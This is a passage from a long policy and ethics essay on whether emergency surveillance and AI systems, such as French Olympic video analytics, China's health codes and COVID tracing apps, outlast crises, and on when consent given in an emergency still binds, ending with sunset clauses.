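The latest extension came before the second period ended. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that a wider security law extended the experiment to 2030, and the government's wording in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) gives the end date as 31 December. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August.

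The law also extends the software's use to public buildings and other places that face a continuing or exceptional risk, and the interior minister will decide which ones. The government gave a tourist site as an example. La Quadrature du Net says that authorisations can last up to three months and be renewed for as long as the threat continues, which could make them almost permanent. The risk of terrorism at a famous monument may never end, although an official would have to renew the authorisation each time.

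In the Assemblée nationale, supporters of extending the software's use drew conflicting conclusions from the trial. In a committee record, one deputy argued that the evaluations were inconclusive, partly because there had been too little time to choose and set up the software, and that preparations for the next Games should therefore start earlier. In an amendment, other supporters said that the Olympic trial had proved the software useful and that this justified the extension. Socialist deputies, however, cited the trial's errors in a proposal to keep the 2027 end date.

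If success, an inconclusive result and a new sporting event all count as reasons to continue a system, the public can learn little about when it will end from hearing it called an "experiment". An inconclusive trial can be a good reason to run a better one, but supporters could more credibly call the system an experiment if they stated in advance what error rate would make them stop.

There is little direct evidence of public consent. A May 2026 bill in the French Senate proposed to apply the Olympic provisions generally and cited a finding that 72% of French people wanted a democratic debate on AI and video surveillance. Opponents of the cameras can want a debate as much as supporters do, so the figure is not evidence of acceptance.

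French legislators and courts have so far blocked some attempts at wider use. A text from the Assemblée nationale would have let shops use similar software to detect theft until the end of 2027, but a parliamentary committee removed an amendment based on that text from the 2026 security law. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in *Nice* that the city could not use algorithms to analyse footage from cameras at school entrances.

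### Red health codes for bank customers

China's health codes began in Hangzhou in February 2020 and spread across the country within weeks. People opened the code on their phones to enter shops, stations and workplaces. A green code let them in, while a yellow or red one could mean quarantine. Local authorities ran the system under their epidemic-control powers, and no dedicated national law governed the codes. But that February, the national internet regulator did prohibit anyone from using personal information collected for epidemic control for any other purpose.

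Local officials in Henan province broke that rule in 2022. Several rural banks had frozen withdrawals, and customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. Many found their codes had turned red. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes people who arrived by train, scanned the code at the station exit, and saw their own codes turn red, which kept them from leaving.

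A district health office said that only people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance had received red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022). The later investigation contradicted this. Sixth Tone reports that 1,317 depositors received red codes and that only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. The other 871, about two-thirds, could hardly have broken a rule about arriving in the city.

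China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that two senior officials ordered the change and asked two others and a manager at a data company to carry it out. A few people with access were able to turn an infection-control system into a way to stop a protest, without a legislature approving the new use and without changing how the code worked.

The public reaction had some effect. China Daily reports that the city opened its investigation after the story spread on social media, and the authorities punished all five people. In July, however, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported that some depositors had received red codes once more. The report does not establish whether the cause was another deliberate order or a fault, but punishing the five people had not restored confidence that a red code meant a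 risk of infection.

Earlier, in May 2020, Hangzhou's health authority had openly proposed changing the code's purpose, with a permanent version that would score residents on habits such as sleep, exercise and drinking. After strong criticism online, the plan did not go ahead.

China stopped requiring health codes in most places when it abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. Guangdong province announced in February 2023 that it would close several functions of its code and delete the related data, and the city of Wuxi said in March that it had destroyed a billion pieces of pandemic data. Local authorities ran their codes separately, so these announcements do not show what happened to the data elsewhere.

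### Three apps that closed

Norway's first Smittestopp app ended long before the pandemic. The public health institute launched it in April 2020 under a temporary regulation. The app was voluntary, but it sent Bluetooth contacts and GPS locations to a central database. From the start, it was meant both to trace contacts and to study how people moved, and users could not agree to one use without the other.

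In June, Norway's data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the app's data processing. It argued that infections were low, that too few people used the app for it to be effective, and that the institute had not shown a need for location data. The institute disagreed but stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. A replacement without location tracking launched that December. Norway still wanted an app of this kind, but closed the first one because an independent regulator judged it too intrusive.

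Germany's Corona-Warn-App was designed from the beginning to check for contacts on users' phones, by comparing their stored contact records with anonymous codes from people who had tested positive. The server deleted these codes after about two weeks and never held a national register of who had met whom. The app's legal basis was users' consent, and the government rejected calls for a dedicated law.

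The app gained new functions, including venue check-ins, test results and vaccination certificates. These stayed close to the original aim of managing the epidemic, but someone who installed a warning tool in 2020 had not necessarily agreed to carry an entry pass in 2021. Warnings stopped at the end of April 2023, and in June the government put the app into "sleep mode". Certificates stayed on users' phones, and the government could revive the app in another pandemic.

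Unlike the Corona-Warn-App, the German app Luca was designed in a way that let police obtain its users' data. Many states paid for this private app, which registered guests at restaurants and events and stored their encrypted details centrally. In late 2021, police in Mainz used it to find 21 possible witnesses after a man died following a fall outside a restaurant, although German law prohibited this use of the data.

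The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales also kept contact records on phones. In October 2020 the government allowed police to check whether the separate manual tracing service had told a particular person to isolate, but this did not cover the app, which did not record users' names. In April 2021, Apple and Google blocked a government update to the app that would have prompted infected users to upload the list of venues they had visited, because it broke the companies' rules for tracing apps.

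The government closed the app on 27 April 2023, when far fewer people were testing and vaccination had reduced the danger. The app had lost majority support among smartphone users more than two years earlier, which suggests that officials were responding more to the reduced need for it than to its unpopularity.

### Testing the ratchet claim

The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power works like a ratchet. It expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but remains greater than it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and businesses that benefit from the new powers defend them, and the public gets used to them. Governments can also reuse old emergency laws for new purposes. In 1933 President Roosevelt relied partly on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law, to close the country's banks.

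The comparison can be written as:

**Ratchet effect = powers after the crisis − powers the government would have had without it**

A before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the effect of a crisis on surveillance powers, as it can with public opinion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has 10 surveillance powers before a crisis, 18 at its height and 13 three years after it began. The government has three more powers than before the crisis, but if it had already been adding one a year, it would have reached 13 anyway, and the ratchet effect would be zero.

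The table shows what was left in each of the six cases.

| System | Status | Personal data | What could outlast the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Dismantled in 2024 | Deleted, except for one murder case | Almost nothing specific to the system |
| French video analysis | Authorised until the end of 2030 | The cameras keep filming | A legal framework wider than the one from 2023 |
| Chinese health codes | Mostly out of use since December 2022 | Some authorities announced deletion | Local databases and experience of using them |
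| First Smittestopp app | Closed in 2020 | Deleted | A less intrusive replacement |
| Corona-Warn-App | Dormant since June 2023 | Contact records stayed on phones | An app that officials could revive |
| NHS COVID-19 app | Closed in April 2023 | Contact records stayed on phones | Experience and research findings |

France fits the claim best, since the software's legal scope is now wider than during the Olympics. But cities and companies had been promoting this kind of surveillance for years, and Nice wanted it for its schools, so the Games may only have brought forward an authorisation that parliament would have given by 2026 anyway.

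TraceTogether counts against the ratchet, at least in its simplest form. The police power that caused the scandal was older than the pandemic. The crisis gave police a new source of data to use it on, and the government later destroyed almost all of that data. The closure of the three European apps is also evidence against the ratchet, though not very strong. The apps were voluntary and gave the authorities little power over anyone, so officials had less to lose by closing them than by giving up a tax or a police power.

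Higgs was also writing about government as a whole. A country could close its tracing app and still come out of the pandemic with more data-sharing, closer ties to technology companies and a public more used to showing a code to enter a building. Six case histories of individual systems cannot rule that out.

### Three routes to permanence

The French cameras stayed in use through formal renewal, in which legislators extend a programme before or after it expires. Renewal is public, so opponents can object and courts can review it. But a series of short extensions can make a system permanent without anyone having to defend making it permanent. The emergency notices behind OpenSAFELY were also renewed several times.

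A system or its data can stay in use for new purposes even if the original need disappears. In Singapore, the law eventually authorised such function creep for seven categories of offence, while the Henan red codes had no authorisation. An end date would not have prevented either, because both happened while the systems were still needed for the epidemic. Deleting the data later does not undo such uses, so a depositor whom a red code kept from a protest gains nothing when the province destroys its records.

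Equipment, contracts or data infrastructure can also remain in place under another name. Indonesia's COVID-19 app, PeduliLindungi, became SatuSehat, a national health data platform. England's pandemic Data Store led to the Federated Data Platform, and Palantir was involved in both English systems. In both countries, an official could truthfully say that the emergency programme was over, even though part of it had become the basis for something permanent.

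Reuse is not always a problem. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Further Step Down of TraceTogether Programme as Singapore Exits Acute Phase* (2023) says that the government collected TraceTogether tokens for refurbishment and recycling. Reusing the tokens in this way need not preserve any surveillance. A national health record may also be worth building for its own sake. The concern is whether the new system keeps personal data or powers that people accepted only for the emergency. Whether that breaches their consent is a separate question.

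### How often systems survive

The histories of TraceTogether and Smittestopp show that police may seek contact-tracing data and that a government may close an app in the middle of a pandemic. Case histories like these can't show how likely either outcome is.

One of the six systems is still authorised and operating as an emergency or event measure. Even if the six were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. And they were not, since journalists and researchers write more about systems that cause a scandal than about ones that quietly shut down. Adding Taiwan's text-message check-in system, which ran only from May 2021 to April 2022, and Australia's COVIDSafe app, which closed in August 2022, would make closure look more typical, while adding Indonesia's app would make it look less so.

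To calculate a reliable survival rate, researchers would need to list every system that governments introduced, starting at launch, and track each one for years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's database of contact-tracing apps and digital vaccine passports in 34 countries is a useful start, but it does not cover cameras, location data from phone companies or police use of drones. Apps may be unusually easy to close, because users can delete them and everyone can see when they stop working. If so, a survival rate for apps alone would understate the rate for systems that run in the background.

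Researchers would also have to decide what counts as survival. Between February 2023 and January 2024, TraceTogether collected no data but could still be restarted. Counting it as closed during that period would credit the government with keeping its promise a year early, but counting every dormant app as a survivor would put the Corona-Warn-App in the same category as street cameras that are still operating.

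## When agreement given in an emergency still binds

Whether a system should have survived the crisis depends partly on whether people agreed to it, what exactly they agreed to, and whether their agreement was valid. Counting the systems that survive doesn't answer these questions. Officials may have wronged an app's users even if they closed it after two months, and people may have permitted a camera network for all ten years it ran.

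Philosophers have worked out the conditions of valid consent mainly for patients and surgeons, not for AI. Valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent also has a scope, meaning that it permits some acts and not others. A patient can normally withdraw it.

### Information, competence and withdrawal

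In an emergency there is little time to explain a new system, and it may not yet be clear how well it works. Honest ignorance does not make consent invalid. Patients can consent to a new drug whose side effects researchers have not yet discovered. Likewise, people can consent to a tracing app if the health ministry admits that it does not know whether the app will reduce infections. But a false assurance can invalidate consent, even if it was given innocently, such as the promise that Singapore would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. Someone who relied on that promise could not weigh the risk that police would access their data.

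Fear rarely makes anyone incompetent to decide. Most people facing major surgery are afraid, and if fear invalidated their consent, surgeons could rarely operate. The encyclopedia describes a similar worry about "undue inducement", an offer so tempting that it clouds a person's judgement, such as cash for a kidney. Philosophers who have examined the idea tend to find that people lose the ability to reason less often than those who raise the worry assume. Someone too panicked to take in what an official tells her is not competent at that moment, but few people stay that panicked throughout an epidemic.

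How easily people can withdraw their agreement depends on the technology. A patient who has agreed to a treatment several times can still refuse it the next day, and a phone user can delete an app, but a pedestrian can withdraw from a street camera only by avoiding the street. Staying in a system is weak evidence of continuing agreement, since many British users kept the NHS app installed while support for it fell.

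### Pressure from people and pressure from circumstances

Voluntariness is the condition an emergency seems most likely to undermine. A patient with appendicitis agrees to surgery because she may die without it, and nobody thinks the surgeon wrongs her by operating. If the surgeon had obtained her agreement at gunpoint, it would be invalid, even though in both cases she has only one acceptable option.

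Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, uses control to explain why a threat can invalidate consent when a medical emergency does not. A person who makes a powerful threat takes over a decision that belongs to someone else, while a patient with appendicitis has bad options but still makes the choice herself. On Millum's account, a threat invalidates consent only if it is both illegitimate and powerful enough to control the decision. A robber who threatens only to mock his victim does not control what the victim does with his money. A woman who tells her boyfriend she will leave him unless he pays rent may well control his decision, but she has a right to leave, so his consent to pay is valid.

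Consent given in an emergency can be valid even when people are partly to blame for the emergency. According to the encyclopedia, American military doctors in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake could permissibly amputate the legs of consenting patients to save their lives. This was so whether the injuries had purely natural causes or were partly due to negligent builders or past American interference in Haitian politics. A government that handled an epidemic badly can therefore still receive valid consent to a measure that helps.

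Consent is different when someone narrows a person's options to get her agreement. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* contrasts a cancer patient, whose consent to a nasty treatment is valid, with a man whose assailant will kill him unless he "donates" a kidney to the assailant's sister.

In an epidemic, both kinds of pressure can act on the same person. A woman who installs a tracing app because she fears infection consents validly. If the government then bars people without the app from shops, some of the pressure comes from the party that wants her data. *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver, 2021) proposes a test for a related problem that also helps here. It requires, among other things, that a person's options include everything the recipient of her consent has a duty to offer her. A government presumably owes everyone access to a pharmacy, so it has to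 provide a way in without the app, such as a paper form. It may have no duty to open nightclubs during an epidemic. If it opens them to app users only, it adds an option, and someone who installs the app to go dancing can hardly say the government forced her.

The pressure may also come from a third party. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who does not join a health agency's voluntary tracking scheme. If the threat is illegitimate, Millum would call the worker's consent invalid even though the agency did nothing wrong. Millum's example of a tattooist bears on what the agency should do when it finds out. A customer faces a beating from someone else unless she gets a tattoo. If the tattooist cannot prevent the beating and she asks him to go ahead, he may. If he has an easy alternative that she prefers, he must take it instead of tattooing her. The test is what the two would decide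 together if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

The health agency does have an easy alternative. It can confirm to the employer that the worker has registered and then collect none of her data. If it already holds her data, another of Millum's cases is relevant. A man innocently receives cash that someone else has forced a woman to give him, and when she later asks for it back, he ought to return it. By the same reasoning, the agency should delete the worker's data.

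### Whether promises made from fear bind

Hobbes took a stricter view in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that a promise made from fear is binding where there is no government. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom must pay it, because he received his life in exchange. Even under a government, a man who promises money to a thief owes it until the law releases him. Hobbes added that when an agreement requires one side to trust the other, only a cause of fear that arises afterwards can void it, since any cause that already existed did not stop them from agreeing.

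The best objection comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, which argues that nobody can gain a right by committing a crime. If a robber forces a man at knifepoint to seal deeds transferring his estate, the robber gains no title to it, even though the man sealed the deeds himself. Promises extorted by unlawful force "bind not at all", Locke wrote, because the robber must give back whatever he took by force, including the promise.

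This answer is convincing about robbers, but it does not apply to agreements made from fear of a virus or a flood, where no wrongdoer has taken anything. Hobbes is therefore still partly right, because fear of circumstances alone does not make an agreement void. A government that deliberately exaggerated the danger would be closer to Locke's robber, although it would use deception instead of force.

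Even so, Hobbes gives little help to an official who wants to keep a system running. He was discussing promises, which restrict the person who makes them. Consent gives someone else permission, and a person can usually withdraw it unless she has promised not to. A user who asks a health agency to delete her data after an epidemic is not breaking a promise.

### What people agreed to

Suppose that everyone who joined an emergency system was well informed and under no improper pressure. Their agreement may still not cover what happens to the system later. The argument has four steps:

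1. Consent permits an act under a particular description. A patient who lets a doctor examine a mole has not agreed to let her remove it.
2. The description that people accept in an emergency usually includes a purpose and often a period, such as using location records to trace infections during the epidemic.
3. Using the records after the epidemic, or for another purpose, does not fit that description, even if the data and software are the same.
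4. The original agreement therefore does not permit the later use. The agency needs either a new agreement or a justification that does not depend on agreement.

The argument depends most on the second step, which is a claim about what people had in mind. The evidence mostly supports it, because acceptance of data use in the German and American surveys varied with its purpose. But when sign-up terms are vague, someone has to decide what the agreement covered.

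*Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) reviews the philosopher Tom Dougherty's view that consent covers an act only if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person meant to include it. That evidence includes what the recipient already has and what a diligent recipient would gather. Ichikawa objects that consent should not depend on what the recipient happens to know. If a neighbour asks to use someone's back yard and a passing train drowns out the "yes", the owner has still consented, but the neighbour has a separate duty to check.

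The two views have much the same practical result for a government agency with vague sign-up terms. On Dougherty's view, the agency lacks consent to use the data after the epidemic, while on Ichikawa's it may have consent but would be reckless to go ahead without asking.

Expecting an emergency system to stay is different from permitting it to. Defenders of a lasting system might argue that people knew it could stay, since governments have kept emergency powers before, but this shows at most that people expected it. If a woman lends her car to a brother who always returns things late, she may expect him to keep it for an extra week without having given him permission.

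The reply is stronger if the terms openly said that the system might continue. Open-ended agreement can be valid. Since 2018, US federal rules have allowed people who give blood in a medical trial to authorise its use in future trials without specifying each one. If an app's sign-up page clearly said that the health ministry could keep using the data after the epidemic, users agreed to that, and the scope argument fails. They might still object to the terms if refusing the later use meant going without infection warnings, because the ministry would then have used the emergency to obtain something that the emergency did not require.

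Hobbes's chapter suggests another argument for a wide scope. Whoever grants a right also grants the means of enjoying it, so a man who sells a mill can't turn away the stream that drives it. Agreeing to epidemic control might then include agreeing to provide whatever data it requires. But the argument justifies only what epidemic control needs, which might include keeping dormant software in case of another wave but would hardly include keeping everyone's old location records.

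### Systems that never ask each person

People do not sign up for most public systems. A city that analyses camera footage does not ask every pedestrian for permission, and it could not run the system if each had a veto. According to the encyclopedia, governments change traffic rules, with large effects on the number of accidents, without anyone thinking that each citizen has to consent.

Such systems rely on collective authorisation, which should meet similar conditions. Legislators need accurate information about the system and a real opportunity to reject it. They must specify in the law what the system is for and how long it may run, and a later parliament must be able to repeal the law. The same limit on scope applies, so a law that permits cameras for a festival does not permit them the following winter. But unlike an agency, which cannot widen a user's consent on her behalf, a parliament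 can widen its own authorisation by passing another law.

Hume observed in *Of the Original Contract* that in the Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. A modern parliament has a much better claim to represent the public, but someone who voted against the winning party still has not agreed to the cameras that party introduces. If the cameras may film her anyway, it must be because the procedure was fair and the law protects her basic rights.

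Officials can try to get around this by treating people's behaviour as agreement. *Consenting Adults*, from Harvard's Justice course, summarises Locke's version, in which people give "tacit consent" to the laws of the majority by choosing to live in a society. A patient who silently holds out her arm to a nurse with a needle does tacitly consent to a blood test, because both know what the gesture means and she could pull her arm away.

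Hume argued that people do not consent to a government merely by living under it. He thought consent can be implied only if a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they owe allegiance because of where they were born. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day also cannot simply leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

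A commuter whose only station has AI cameras is in a similar but milder position. If she stayed away, she would lose her job rather than her life, but walking past the cameras is still weak evidence that she accepts them. A tourist who reads about the cameras before buying a concert ticket comes closer to agreeing. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who knows a country's laws before settling there.

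The captain in the ship story may still have authority, because somebody has to steer. Hume thought governments usually rest on something other than consent. Saving lives might likewise justify a camera system, even without consent. Officials should then defend the system on that ground and accept that the case for it weakens as the danger passes.

Hypothetical consent is what people would have agreed to if asked. In *Hypothetical Consent*, Enoch (2017) gives the example of an unconscious patient, whom a doctor may perhaps treat because she would surely have agreed if she were awake. Enoch distinguishes two reasons to care about a person's consent. One is that her life should fit her deepest commitments, and knowing what she would have chosen helps with that. The other is that she should have the final say, which a guess about her answer cannot give her.

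The appeal to hypothetical consent is even weaker for public systems, because officials, unlike doctors treating an unconscious patient, can ask the people affected, at the latest when the emergency is over. It is also unclear which hypothetical answer should count, since someone might have agreed to phone tracking at the height of an epidemic but refused it a year later.

### Three explanations of a crisis shift

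Suppose acceptance of a camera system rises from 40% to 60% during a series of attacks, and officials want to keep the system afterwards. Whether the increase supports keeping it depends on why people changed their minds. They may have learned something true, for example that the software finds lost children quickly. They may still value privacy but have given more weight to safety while the attacks continued. Or fear may have distorted their judgement, leading them to exaggerate the danger or support a measure that would not help.

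| Explanation | What it implies for a lasting deployment | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People learned something true | The higher support is a reason to keep the system for as long as the facts hold | Support stays high after the danger passes, and people who know most about the system moved the same way |
| Priorities changed with circumstances | The support was a good reason to use the system in the crisis, but not afterwards | Support rises and falls with the danger, and only for measures that help |
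| Fear distorted judgement | The higher support was a poor reason even during the crisis | People backed measures that could not help, or regret their answers once calm, although they have learned nothing new |

Support may fall after a crisis because people's priorities have changed or because their fear has faded. Suppose 60% accepted phone tracking at the height of an epidemic, but only 30% accept it a year later. Pollsters could help separate the two explanations by also asking whether the government should track phones if an equally dangerous epidemic broke out. If 60% say yes, people have probably kept the same values and applied them to a safer world. If only 35% do, many now think their earlier answer was a mistake. They may have been panicking, or they may have learned that the tracking did not work, so pollsters should also ask what they believe about its results. People who feel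 safe may misjudge how they would feel in danger, so the answers would be good evidence but not proof.

Lasting support does not prove that people have learned about the system either, because they may just have got used to it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) notes that people sometimes come to prefer what they think they can get, and that consent seems less than fully effective when it rests on preferences formed without good information. If a city publishes its cameras' successes and hides their errors, lasting support is weak evidence that people would approve of the system if they knew its full record.

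The explanations can all be true at once, for different people or different measures. In the German surveys, the recovery in acceptance of collecting contact data suggests that people's priorities changed, while the continued fall in acceptance for medical records suggests that some of the early support came from the initial shock.

### Doubts about the danger of panic

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt the theory that panic leads to bad policy and that the law should therefore restrain governments in emergencies. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they accept that people and officials panic, but object that the theory expects frightened people to control their own fear. They found little evidence that constitutions or other laws solve this problem. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they argue that democracy is no more likely to fail in emergencies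 than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct its failures during emergencies.

A new policy may also be a sensible response to a new situation. In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, the legal scholar Mark Tushnet (2004) responded to Posner and Vermeule's first article. In their reply, Posner and Vermeule (2004) discuss his suggestions that an emergency can give decision-makers better information and change the constraints on them. They add that emergencies have often made good reforms possible as well as bad ones.

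Vermeule also distinguishes the complaint that an emergency law gives the government too much power from the complaint that legislators passed it in haste or fear. Critics often conflate the two. A legislature can pass a good law in two frantic days, so evidence of panic does not prove that the law is bad.

These are good reasons not to dismiss crisis opinion just because people were afraid, but they are weaker support for a claim that people consented. A policy can be wise even if people never validly agreed to it, just as an operation can benefit a patient who never consented to it. A rushed or misleading process therefore weakens consent even if the policy turns out well.

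Posner and Vermeule's arguments are also compatible with asking people again later. If frightened people cannot control their fear, it makes sense to ask them once they are no longer frightened. Asking again matters more if government power works like a ratchet, growing in emergencies but not shrinking afterward, as the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* argues. Posner and Vermeule reject the ratchet theory because, they say, it lacks a mechanism that would produce this pattern, but even a small risk that they are wrong is a reason to ask again.

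### Bans adopted after a failure

Crisis opinion is an uncertain basis for banning a system as well as for approving one. Vermeule has argued that panic can favour liberty as well as security: "panicked crowds may run in any direction" (quoted in History News Network's *Libertarian Panics*). A vivid story about a wrongful arrest can make people exaggerate the danger of facial recognition, just as a vivid attack can make them exaggerate the danger of terrorism.

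Suppose a robotaxi kills a child and the city council bans the cars the following week, with the support of 70% of residents. Residents may have learned that the company hid earlier crashes, which would be a good reason for a ban until the company changes. They may care more about street safety while the investigation is open, which would support a suspension. Or they may have ignored how many children human drivers kill, in which case the 70% is weak grounds for a lasting ban. An official who would discount a surge of approval after a terrorist attack should be equally willing to discount this disapproval.

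Individuals generally need less justification to refuse something than to approve it. According to the encyclopedia, a patient's "no" to an intervention in her body often counts even if she lacks the information or capacity to give a valid "yes". A public ban, however, also binds people who don't object. A resident who refuses to ride in a robotaxi decides only for herself, while a council that bans robotaxis also decides for a blind resident who wants to use one. The ban therefore needs collective authorisation, just as approval does. But if nobody can avoid a system, as with street cameras, a ban may be the only way to respect those who object, which makes it more like a personal refusal.

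Reversibility can justify treating approvals and bans differently, but only by degree. Let p be the chance that people would reject the system once calm, W the harm of deploying a system they would reject, and D the harm of delaying one they would approve. Going ahead has an expected cost of p × W, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, so waiting is better when:

**p > D / (D + W)**

If both mistakes do 10 units of harm, the city should wait when the chance of later rejection is above 50%. If the system would create a permanent database of faces that criminals could steal, W might be 40, and the city should wait when the chance is above 20%. But if delay during an ongoing disaster would lead to deaths, D might be 100. The city should then go ahead, even with the database, unless the chance of rejection is above about 71%.

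Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why banning a system when in doubt is not always the cautious choice. A three-month suspension is usually easy to reverse. A permanent ban may drive a company out of the city for good, and deaths that safer cars would have prevented can't be undone. Temporary decisions deserve more leeway than permanent ones, whether they allow a system or stop it.

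### What emergency medical research can teach

Medicine already has rules for acting before a patient can consent. Some treatments for cardiac arrest or severe head injury have to begin within minutes, while the patient is unconscious, and researchers can't improve them without testing them on such patients. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lets a US ethics committee approve these trials without each patient's prior consent. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which introduced the rule, called it a "narrow exception". The table applies the rule's main conditions to an AI system that a government introduces in a disaster.

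| Condition for a US trial | Does it carry over to a public AI system? |
|---|---|
| The patient's life is in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Yes. Officials should show that people are in serious danger and that existing methods are not good enough |
| The patient cannot consent, and there is no time to reach a representative | Only in part. Most of the public is conscious, and a council can often meet within days |
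| The trial may directly benefit the patient | Sometimes. A system that finds trapped people may help those it tracks, while one that identifies suspects mainly helps others |
| Researchers consult the community and publish their plans before the trial | Yes, if officials do this before the disaster |
| An independent committee monitors the data | Yes |
| Researchers inform the patient as soon as feasible, and she may leave without penalty | Informing people carries over. Leaving may be impossible, for example with street cameras |

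Suppose an AI system uses phone signals to find survivors under collapsed buildings after an earthquake. For the first few days it meets most of the conditions, because trapped people are in mortal danger, rescuers can't ask them for consent, and the search is for their benefit. Six weeks later, the city wants to use the same records to find people living in condemned buildings. By then, officials can ask the residents for consent, and they may lose their homes if they are found. The emergency exception would not cover the new use, even if the city had a good reason for it.

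American and European rules differ on what should happen once a patient recovers. The US provision on informing patients afterwards gives them the right to stop taking part at any time. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation goes further and requires researchers to seek consent for the patient to continue, an approach known as deferred consent. If the patient or her representative refuses, the researchers must tell whoever refused about the right to object to the use of data already collected.

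The difference matters for people who never reply. If a city copied only the right to leave, anyone who ignored its message would stay in the system, whereas a city that required consent to continue would remove them. Requiring consent works better for an app or a health record, where the operator can separate one person's data from another's. It would not work for software that monitors crowds, because the decision to continue has to be collective.

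Deferred consent also can't make the original intervention consensual. A patient who wakes up and approves of the trial has agreed to what happens from then on, but what researchers did while she was unconscious must still be justified by the reasons they had at the time. Similarly, a vote for a tracking system after an epidemic would authorise its future use without showing that its introduction was legitimate.

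The medical rules also protect people who are easily exploited. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that the US health department's parallel waiver does not apply to research involving prisoners or pregnant women. A government could likewise exclude prisons or refugee camps from an emergency AI trial, since people there have little power to object and may find it hardest to leave the system afterwards. But exclusion can deprive people of help, so it makes more sense for an experimental monitoring system than for one that finds earthquake victims.

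The biggest difference is that a medical emergency happens to the patient and not to the people who approve the trial. A patient in cardiac arrest can't think about the trial, but the ethics committee approved it months earlier and consulted people in the community who were in no immediate danger. In an epidemic or after an attack, the officials, their advisers and the public may all be frightened at once. A government that wants the same protection would have to consult people about emergency systems before it needs to use those systems.

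## Rules for approving, renewing and ending emergency deployments

Before a crisis, a government can decide how it will approve an emergency AI or surveillance system, when it will review the system, and what will require it to end the system's use. Most experience with such rules comes from counterterrorism powers, health data and medical products. The EU's AI Act is the main law with emergency rules written for AI. The table lists the five main instruments, which legislators can combine.

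| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power lapses unless legislators renew it | Renewal can become routine |
| Purpose limit with a duty to delete | Operators may use the data for one purpose only and must then destroy it | Officials can break the limit while the system is running |
| Escalating majorities | Each renewal needs a larger share of the votes | Governments can choose a different legal route |
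| Waiting period | Nobody may make the system permanent until a set time has passed | Nobody knows in advance how long is enough |
| Fresh approval | The system must pass the test it would have faced without an emergency | The ordinary test may be weak |

### What a sunset clause changes

A law with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it, while a permanent law continues until they repeal it. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that a sunset clause puts the burden of justifying a power on the government that wants to keep it. In the United States, Congress can repeal a permanent power against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, which takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if every member votes. A power with a sunset clause ends if either chamber fails to pass a renewal.

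Lauenroth contrasts this with the 2001 authorisation to use military force against those behind the September 11 attacks. It had no end date, and President Obama relied on it in 2014 to fight Islamic State, after Congress had failed to revise it or pass a new one.

Critics say sunset clauses help bad laws pass, because a legislator who would reject a permanent camera network may accept a two-year trial. Lauenroth replies that temporary laws and overreach may occur together without one causing the other. But some Britons who had rejected phone tracking accepted it once offered a six-month limit, so an end date can plausibly win support that a permanent measure would not. If people accept a system because it has an end date, it is important that the system really ends.

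### What happened when the dates arrived

The table follows six laws, five of them on security and none specifically on AI.

| Power | What happened at the first expiry date | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 US surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act (2001) | After brief extensions, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 | The other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals |
| Canadian investigative hearings and preventive arrest (2001) | The House of Commons voted against renewal in 2007 | Parliament restored both in 2013 |
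| UK detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects (2001) | Parliament renewed it in 2003 | Parliament replaced it in 2005, after the country's highest court ruled against it |
| Australian questioning and detention powers (2003) | Parliament renewed them in 2006 for ten years | Parliament repealed detention in 2020 but kept questioning |
| US surveillance under Section 702 (2008) | Congress renewed it in 2012 | It lapsed in June 2026 after further renewals |
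| UK Coronavirus Act (2020) | Most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022 | A few lasted slightly longer |

Legislators renewed at least part of the law in four of the six cases. These are well-known laws, not a random sample.

Some renewals involved very little debate. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing the renewal, spoke in 2003 on whether to keep detaining foreign suspects indefinitely. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the control orders that replaced detention. Procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes.

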